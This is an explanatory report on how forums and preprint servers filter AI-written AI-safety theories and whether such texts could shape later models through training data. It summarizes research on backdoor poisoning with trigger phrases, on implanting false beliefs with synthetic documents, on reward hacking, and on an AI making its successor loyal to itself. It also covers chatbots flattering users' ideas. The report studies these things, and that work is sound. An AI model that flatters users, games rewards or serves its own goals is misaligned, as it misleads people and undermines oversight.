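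The submissions have also become harder to judge. In the later note, Raemon reported fewer stories of awakened chatbots and more accounts of machine-learning experiments that the submitter and ChatGPT had worked on for months. These posts used the vocabulary of real research and sounded plausible at a glance, but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The submitters often admitted they weren't experts and said they had tried in good faith to check the work. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate.

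Raemon had asked for a standard essay to show to people whose chatbots had misled them, and the site's team commissioned one from Justis Mills, an editor, who wrote it in 2025. Mills explained that models are extremely good at inferring what a user wants from small clues, and that they respond accordingly. A user who seems to want a spiritual conversation with a newly conscious machine gets one, and a user who seems to be a serious researcher close to a breakthrough gets the encouragement that a researcher's assistant would give in a movie. Mills thought that a model would call almost any idea good if its coherence was above 3 out of 10, and that asking the model to be "brutally honest" only made it attack everything. These claims are based on an editor's experience with 2025 models rather than on measurements.

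Mills also wrote that a paper written with a model reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and that experienced readers, having opened dozens of worthless ones, give up as soon as they recognize the style. Mills advised authors to write the idea down without help, in a few sentences if possible, and show it to other people. One reader, who had come to believe that their own theory would win rights for machines, thanked Mills for saving their life.

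### Two forums, two kinds of filter

LessWrong's first detailed rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could have a model's help if they vouched for everything in the result, spent at least one minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the style condition amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

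Under the rules of March 2026, authors can publish a model's text if they put it in a labeled block that names the model. They must also label text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person revised. Light editing needs no label, and neither do facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help but wrote up in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that contain too much unlabeled AI text, including those by established users. Newcomers whose posts are mostly labeled blocks can expect a rejection even if they use the blocks correctly.

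The official reason is that readers want to know whose beliefs they are reading, which is the argument about testimony. Raemon had given a more practical reason in 2025, which is that moderators need to be able to rely on posts being true without spending much attention on them, so it isn't enough for a particular post to be true. By one moderator's account, the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting the dozen obvious cases, or 25 to 75 seconds on each. In that time a moderator can recognize a chatbot's style but can't find the false assumption in a theory of alignment.

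The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often write about AI risk, at first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Its moderators found that people who had used AI only for research added needless disclosures. Some low-effort AI-written posts began with an assurance that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. This supports the LessWrong staff's doubts about accepting an author's declaration that they stand by a text.

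On July 3, 2026, the forum replaced these disclosures with automatic labels. The detection software Pangram, which LessWrong also uses, scores each post, and the forum labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabeled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. They can also make a low-quality post less visible, but they let readers decide whether to read AI-written work.

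A newcomer's chatbot-written theory would therefore probably not appear on LessWrong but could appear on the Effective Altruism Forum with a label. The label would help people who want to avoid AI-written posts. It may have little effect on those who read the post anyway, since labels did not significantly change how much AI-written policy messages shifted people's views.

### Preprint servers

arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, tightened its rules four times in a year:

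- In October 2025 it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, as it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025).
- In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously an academic email address had been enough.
- In May 2026 it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit a model's output without checking it.
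- In October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time.

The first rule may matter most for AI safety. 404 Media describes position papers as the academic equivalent of opinion pieces and quotes arXiv as saying it receives hundreds of review articles a month. Many theoretical safety proposals are arguments without new results, so a moderator could easily classify one as a position paper. Its author would then have to get it through peer review, which is poorly suited to such arguments.

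The submission cap is the least relevant, because a person with one theory needs to submit it only once. arXiv adopted the cap to cope with high volume. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's.

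arXiv mostly suspends authors for carelessness. According to CERN Courier (2026), it requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the author didn't check the text, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. An author who removes these traces is safe from suspension, even if the theory's argument is hopeless. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, warned that detection tools soon stop being useful as models improve and authors adapt.

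SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, filtered papers by topic instead. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, although it accepted some empirical research on AI in society. The pause applied to safety theories written entirely by hand as well as those written by chatbots. Cohen, the server's director, wrote that it was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to draft a policy, which followed in March 2026. SocArXiv's moderators use their own judgment and do not defer to automated systems, whereas both forums rely on detection software. Cohen suggested that people with work produced by models try aiXiv, a server that accepts it.

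### Two authors' accounts

Two authors have described developing a theory with a model. The first had been working on a project in the style of early cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) when they came across eggsyntax's essay on breakthroughs that aren't real. The description closely matched their situation, and they felt "crushed and humiliated". But they believed the model had only helped organize their own reasoning, half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply, and kept working with a constant sense of dread.

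The experts they contacted for a second opinion never replied, and they thought this was probably because the experts were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. They didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to write a paper for peer review because reviewers would be obliged to evaluate it in good faith. They thought eggsyntax's warning could discourage some people with sensible ideas, but they didn't ask eggsyntax to soften it.

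The other author's post about alignment began in conversations with GPT-4o. They used that model, which they knew was very sycophantic, to explore strange ideas, then pasted its output into Claude, which they found more grounded, to weed out the bad ones. The post reached 35 karma, LessWrong's running total of votes, and the author took this as a sign that readers hadn't dismissed it as AI-generated junk. The score is only a modest sign of quality, since a moderator had seen plainly AI-generated junk reach about 20 karma.

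The second author's precautions seem sensible, but two accounts aren't enough to tell which habits work. People who are still convinced by a bad theory, or who gave up on a good one, are also less likely to write about the experience.

### Who gets filtered out by mistake?

Neel Nanda's exchange with the LessWrong moderators is a good test of the March rules because nobody doubted the quality of Nanda's work. Nanda dictates drafts for a model to tidy, and listed four popular posts on AI research that the model had helped with substantially. As Nanda read the rules, all four needed labels. Nanda would rather have broken the rules or published on a personal blog than label them, because Nanda thought a labeled block suggests text that isn't worth reading.

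The moderators replied that the posts were fine. All four had scored zero on the site's detector, and cleaning up dictated text counted as light editing. When Nanda proposed that the rules refer to text "written or dictated by a human", a moderator said this seemed reasonable.

That was a sensible outcome for Nanda, but it would not necessarily help an unknown author. A newcomer who worked the same way and read the rules as Nanda did would put the whole post in labeled blocks, and the moderators would probably reject it. A less scrupulous newcomer might omit the label and get through if the detector missed the AI text. One critic of the policy complained more generally that honest authors would stop using models while others gained an advantage by continuing to use them.

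The detector can also make mistakes. One person commented on Mills's essay that LessWrong had rejected their post as AI-written although they hadn't used a model. The critic of the policy cited a 2025 test in which the detector GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. That average isn't the share of essays GPTZero would have flagged, and it doesn't apply to Pangram. Moderators on both forums consider Pangram very accurate, but they usually can't be sure who wrote a post. Even a detector that flagged only 1% of human-written posts (a made-up rate) would have blocked about five of the 507 that LessWrong accepted in February 2026.

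Deciding whether to use a model is harder for people writing in a second language, because it can make their English fluent but may also give the draft the style that makes readers stop reading. Mills thought that broken English was less of a warning sign to LessWrong's readers than a chatbot's prose, and advised against translating with a model. This may be right about how readers react, but it leaves some authors with a text that is hard to follow. The Effective Altruism Forum's guidance lets non-native speakers have a model redraft a post, as long as readers can see that it did so.

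Newcomers already have the fewest other ways to get attention. On arXiv they need an established author to endorse them, and on LessWrong they face the strictest version of the rules. *A Letter to the Editor*, by a newcomer who read the site's list of rejections to learn what it would not accept, supports the rule against AI-written posts but raises concerns about edge cases. Newcomers can still write a short explanation by hand, as Mills recommends, so the rules mainly exclude people who can't or won't do that.

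Some people object that a filter should measure quality rather than authorship. One commenter made this argument in a discussion on Raemon's page and added a second version that Claude had written in about a tenth of the time. Raemon found Claude's version nearly empty compared with the commenter's own, and another reader lost interest in it. The commenter reread it critically, agreed, and concluded that heavy AI use was an acceptable sign of low quality for now, but doubted that this would last.

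One user argued that alignment research done mostly by models must be good to succeed on LessWrong, and that its author must also persuade people to read it despite the AI label. Few people will spend weeks guiding a model through a study if the result looks like everyone else's careless output. A moderator answered that the rules restrict a model's prose, not its research, and that an expert could check a useful result and write it up. The moderator also thought that models could not yet do useful alignment research largely on their own, and that the site would have to rethink its approach if they could.

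The doubt about what models can do looks weaker since OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts. But most arguments about alignment still take an expert's time to check, so better models would not solve the moderators' problem and could make it worse by producing more theories that take hours to refute.

Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap for a similar reason. Someone using AI tools may now go from a question to a result in days, but the cap ties the pace of publication to how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit. Avasthi disclosed that Claude had organized the objection from a spoken or typed rant before Avasthi argued with it and revised the draft. LessWrong would probably have required a label on that post.

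### Where the rules don't reach

Nobody appears to have documented a case of an AI-generated podcast promoting an unvetted AI safety framework. One could arise if an author posted an episode beside a paper, a supporter generated one from a preprint, or a site such as Academia.edu made one automatically. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that there are none, because forums keep lists of rejected posts but nobody keeps a list of podcasts about them, and many Audio Overviews circulate only as private links.

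The forums didn't write their rules with recordings in mind. LessWrong's definition of a model's output covers only text, so a short handwritten post could apparently link to an Audio Overview without a label. Detection software that scores a post's words can't check the contents of a linked recording.

A podcast also hides the clues that make experienced readers suspicious. Someone who would stop reading a chatbot's prose at the second paragraph hears what sounds like two relaxed people talking. The recording also doesn't have to mention that a forum rejected the paper. A listener who did find out might learn only that moderators thought a model had written it, and the author could fairly reply that this doesn't criticize the theory.

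Rejected proposals can turn up elsewhere. One author describes on the Effective Altruism Forum how they submitted a proposed measure of alignment to LessWrong. They took the first feedback to mean that the post was too simple, so they added detail, and then took the next feedback to mean that it was too complex. A moderator explained that their policy was not to read such posts closely enough to judge them. The author then posted in an open discussion thread, and the site banned them. Still hoping for criticism, they put a simplified version on their own blog and submitted the link to Hacker News, a technology forum. They wrote that if they were deluded they would like to know, but somebody would have to explain it in a way they could understand.

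An author in that position could easily make a podcast, though this case didn't involve one. The moderators had good reason to save their time, since they could not write a careful reply to every rejected theory. But when they reject a post unread, experts don't get the chance to criticize it in public.

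## Can such texts change what later models learn about alignment?

Nobody appears to have traced an AI-generated summary of an unvetted theory into a language model, though researchers have traced similar text part of the way. Experiments show that training on large numbers of documents can change what a model states and how it behaves. One podcast transcript is tiny by comparison, but it may be a sizable part of everything written about its subject.

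### From a recording to a training corpus

A recording first has to become text. An author might post a transcript or show notes, or a developer might transcribe the audio. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. Proof News reported the same year that several companies had trained models on subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. It is unknown whether anyone transcribes obscure podcasts for training. The paper behind a podcast is already text, so it is more likely than the podcast to reach a model.

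Next, a crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to find the text. It will probably miss an Audio Overview available only through a private share link, but it may well find a page on the author's own site, even if a forum rejected the same theory. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and most of its pages come from obscure sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted sites by how well other sites link to them. The two least connected groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, held about 70% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text.

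Developers then discard most of what the crawler found. AI companies keep their current methods largely secret, so the best guide is the open datasets. According to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), seven of the most popular ones went through the same basic steps:

1. Software extracts the text from each page.
2. Simple rules drop pages that are too short, in the wrong language or badly formatted.
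3. Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical pages.
4. A trained classifier keeps pages that it rates as high quality.

A podcast transcript in clean English should pass most of the simple filtering rules. The filter for C4, an older dataset, also drops very short lines, so it would remove a host's "Exactly." but leave the explanation before it. Deduplication would reduce five copies of one transcript to one, but it would probably keep five different episodes about the same paper because the hosts use different words each time.

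The most direct evidence on the whole path from web page to training dataset comes from text that was meant to be useless. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tracked pages that opponents of AI put online to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. One site served endless computer-generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl archives from 2025 contained 36 of its pages, and the researchers found one of the 36 in FineWeb, a large public training dataset. Coherent prose about a safety theory would probably be included more often than nonsense, but most such pages might still be left out.

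### Do quality filters favor this kind of prose?

Most quality filters measure how closely a document resembles ones already considered good. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early example. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages, then gave pages that looked like the trusted ones a better chance of inclusion in the training data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the same approach as widely used. Developers choose a set of good documents, rank everything else by how much it resembles them, and keep the top of the ranking, so a false page that reads like a good one will be ranked high.

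Filters that select training documents for quality probably favor synthetic summaries. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes two leading filters. One, used to build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The other, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this collection also includes popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. An Audio Overview transcript is a friendly explanation that a language model wrote as a conversation, so it resembles both parts of the collection. Nobody seems to have published these filters' scores for podcast transcripts.

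Zhang and colleagues did test classifiers on fluent text that was often wrong. The text came from a service that supplies deliberately faulty documents, and three people who checked a sample found at least one defect in about 70% of the prose. The DCLM classifier put 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also rated the faulty text slightly higher than ordinary text from FineWeb, at 1.21 against 1.14. Both scores are well below the 3 that a page needed to be kept in FineWeb-Edu, on a scale that goes up to 5, so this difference is less worrying.

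A complete pipeline can still remove a document that scores well on one classifier. Complete pipelines kept from 0.1% to 50.8% of the faulty prose, depending on the dataset they imitated. But they removed it because its format resembled technical documentation, not because it was wrong, and they removed genuine technical documentation at similar or higher rates.

Some filters are designed to take truth into account. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) proposes rating documents on 11 qualities, including factual accuracy. Such ratings could catch a page with the wrong boiling point of water, but they would work less well for an original theory of alignment, since AI reviewers often approve faulty papers.

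### A small share of everything, a large share of one subject

Inception Point AI's peak of 3,000 episodes a week gives an idea of how much text a podcast company could add to the web. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a transcript has about 2,000 tokens, a year of episodes comes to

3,000 × 52 × 2,000 = 312 million tokens

FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens, so those episodes would make up about one token in 48,000 in a corpus that size. Hardly any of the episodes were about AI safety.

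This percentage is a poor guide to what a model will learn about a particular theory. When a user asks about "recursive value coherence", the made-up theory from earlier, the most relevant training text is whatever mentioned that phrase. Suppose the only such texts are the author's 30-page paper, at about 20,000 tokens, and one podcast transcript of 2,000, both favorable. Together they make up about one part in 700 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but 100% of the text about the theory. A critic who posted a reply as long as the transcript would raise the critical share of that text from zero to 8%.

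The same 22,000 tokens would barely change a model's answers about alignment in general, because thousands of other people have written about it, but many such theories together might. LessWrong's moderators described rejecting roughly ten AI-written posts a day. If each one became a paper and a podcast of this size elsewhere on the web, they would add about 80 million tokens a year. If the existing writing on alignment came to a billion tokens (an invented figure), one year of such theories would be about 7% of the total. They would contradict each other on many points, but because chatbots helped write a lot of them, they might use similar vocabulary and often claim breakthroughs.

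### How many documents does it take?

Even if the only documents on a subject are a paper proposing a theory and one podcast about it, later models may not learn the theory, because models often fail to learn things they have seen only a few times. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that BLOOM, a large open model, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when around ten training documents covered the relevant facts, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

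*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a few hundred documents changed what models learned. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers saw no such effect with 100.

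The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the effect was about equally strong in both. The researchers had similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. So the number of documents mattered much more than their percentage, and a tiny percentage is not reassuring by itself.

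The result doesn't mean that 250 podcasts could make a model accept a theory. Producing gibberish after a strange phrase is a simple habit, and nothing else in the training data contradicts it. To accept a theory, a model would have to connect it with everything else it has learned about AI. The study's largest model was also trained on only 260 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion in FineWeb.

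### Knowing about a theory, accepting it and acting on it

Text about a theory could have three different effects on a later model:

- The model knows that the theory exists and can report what its author claims.
- The model describes the theory as accepted, as if other researchers had confirmed it.
- The model behaves differently, for example by deceiving people more or less often.

There is plenty of evidence that models can learn from such texts that a proposal exists, since they learn about everything else from text too. This knowledge would be harmless, and useful to someone who wanted to know what the author had proposed.

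The best evidence on acceptance comes from experiments that implant false claims. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. They then trained existing models further on these documents, usually 40,000 of them. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves consistently with a claim in many situations. By that standard, they could implant all but the most implausible claims, and more capable models were no less susceptible than weaker ones.

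One of the false claims the researchers used was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Claude 3.5 Haiku then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it both versions and asked which was more likely, it chose the true one. Similarly, a model might mention in passing that a safety theory is established, but express more doubt when a user asks directly whether anyone has tested it.

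*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs, using 24 false claims. After training on documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), a model used the wrong temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models also kept many of the implanted beliefs after debating another model that argued against them. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. "Many researchers accept recursive value coherence" doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it is probably among the easier claims to implant.

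These experiments used far more text than an ordinary author would produce. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each false fact. The documents also came in a concentrated batch near the end of training, whereas web pages about a theory would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Two findings by Wang and colleagues make the experiments somewhat more comparable to podcasts. Synthetic documents taught a model about real recent events roughly as well as real news articles did. On the strictest test of belief, rewording one detailed description many times worked about as well as writing varied documents. Several podcasts about one paper are also rewordings of one description.

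A chatbot that can search the web can learn about the theory much faster, by finding the author's page rather than being trained on it. Text read this way seems to have a weaker hold on what a model believes. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models that had only read a false claim in their instructions often gave it up when challenged, while models trained on documents containing it held on to it. A user who argues with the chatbot may therefore get a more skeptical answer, but a user who only asks what the theory is may get the author's own account.

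### Can writing about AI change how AI behaves?

Two experiments tested whether descriptions of AI can affect a model's conduct. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied a model's tendency to get a high score by violating the intent of a request. One set of documents (149.9 million tokens) described Claude as prone to this, and another (92.3 million) described Claude as never doing it. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.

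In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the unfavorable documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the favorable ones. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Realistic further training to turn the model into an assistant then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviors, such as deception, though smaller effects sometimes remained. The researchers call these results preliminary.

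In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one version's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own.

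| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered. The benefit lasted after all the models had gone through the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples also ended up doing better than the one trained on ordinary text, which the researchers can't fully explain.

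This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence a model, but it has limits. The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The documents also described what AI systems do, while a podcast about a safety theory mostly describes what the theory's author thinks they would do. If the hosts keep repeating that an AI with the right design stays honest, the transcript might slightly resemble the good examples. It could then nudge a model toward honesty while teaching it something false about why AI systems are honest.

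Developers now use this effect deliberately. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow, and reports that this contributed to lower rates of misaligned behavior. Text that a developer selects for this purpose and adds late in training will probably influence a model more than a few amateur podcasts from the web.

The table below shows how long Inception Point AI, at its peak, would have needed to produce the amounts of text used in these experiments.

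| Experiment | Added text | Effect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Half a day |
| Wang and colleagues | Usually 40,000 documents | Answers that fit a false claim | 13 weeks |
| Hu and colleagues | 92 to 150 million tokens | Somewhat less or more reward hacking | 15 to 25 weeks |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | Far fewer bad choices, or slightly more | 18 years |

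The researchers' documents and the company's episodes are comparable only in amount, because the researchers designed their documents to push a model in one direction, while the episodes covered many unrelated subjects. An amateur theorist with one podcast produces far less than the smallest amount in the table.

### The older worry about model collapse

An earlier concern was that AI-written text on any topic would ruin later models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The later models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense, which the researchers called model collapse. The damage was much smaller when each generation was also trained on a tenth of the original text.

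Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not throw away old data when they collect new data. They showed the difference mathematically for a simple kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new output joins the old data, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds

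1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the original data stayed in the mix.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Developers can still use the rest, as well as archives from before 2022, and models have kept improving. But keeping human text in the training data would not protect a model from a flawed theory of alignment if the only text about the theory is favorable.

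### Should posted text be worth training on?

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the independent writer Gwern proposes that people post a model's raw output only as a sample of what the model produces. Otherwise, a person would have to improve the text until it was "worth reading and training on", which includes making sure that the references exist and support what the text attributes to them. Gwern adds that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, because anyone can ask a chatbot for an average answer.

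An author who followed this rule would check a podcast transcript against the paper before posting it, put back each missing "may" and delete any invented quotation. The corrected transcript would be better training material than the raw one, but it would still contain the theory's mistakes.

Labeling the text instead may do little to stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025), the full paper on implanted claims, describes an experiment in which every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most absurd claims but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. Forum labels on AI-written posts are much milder, because they identify who or what wrote the text without calling it false.
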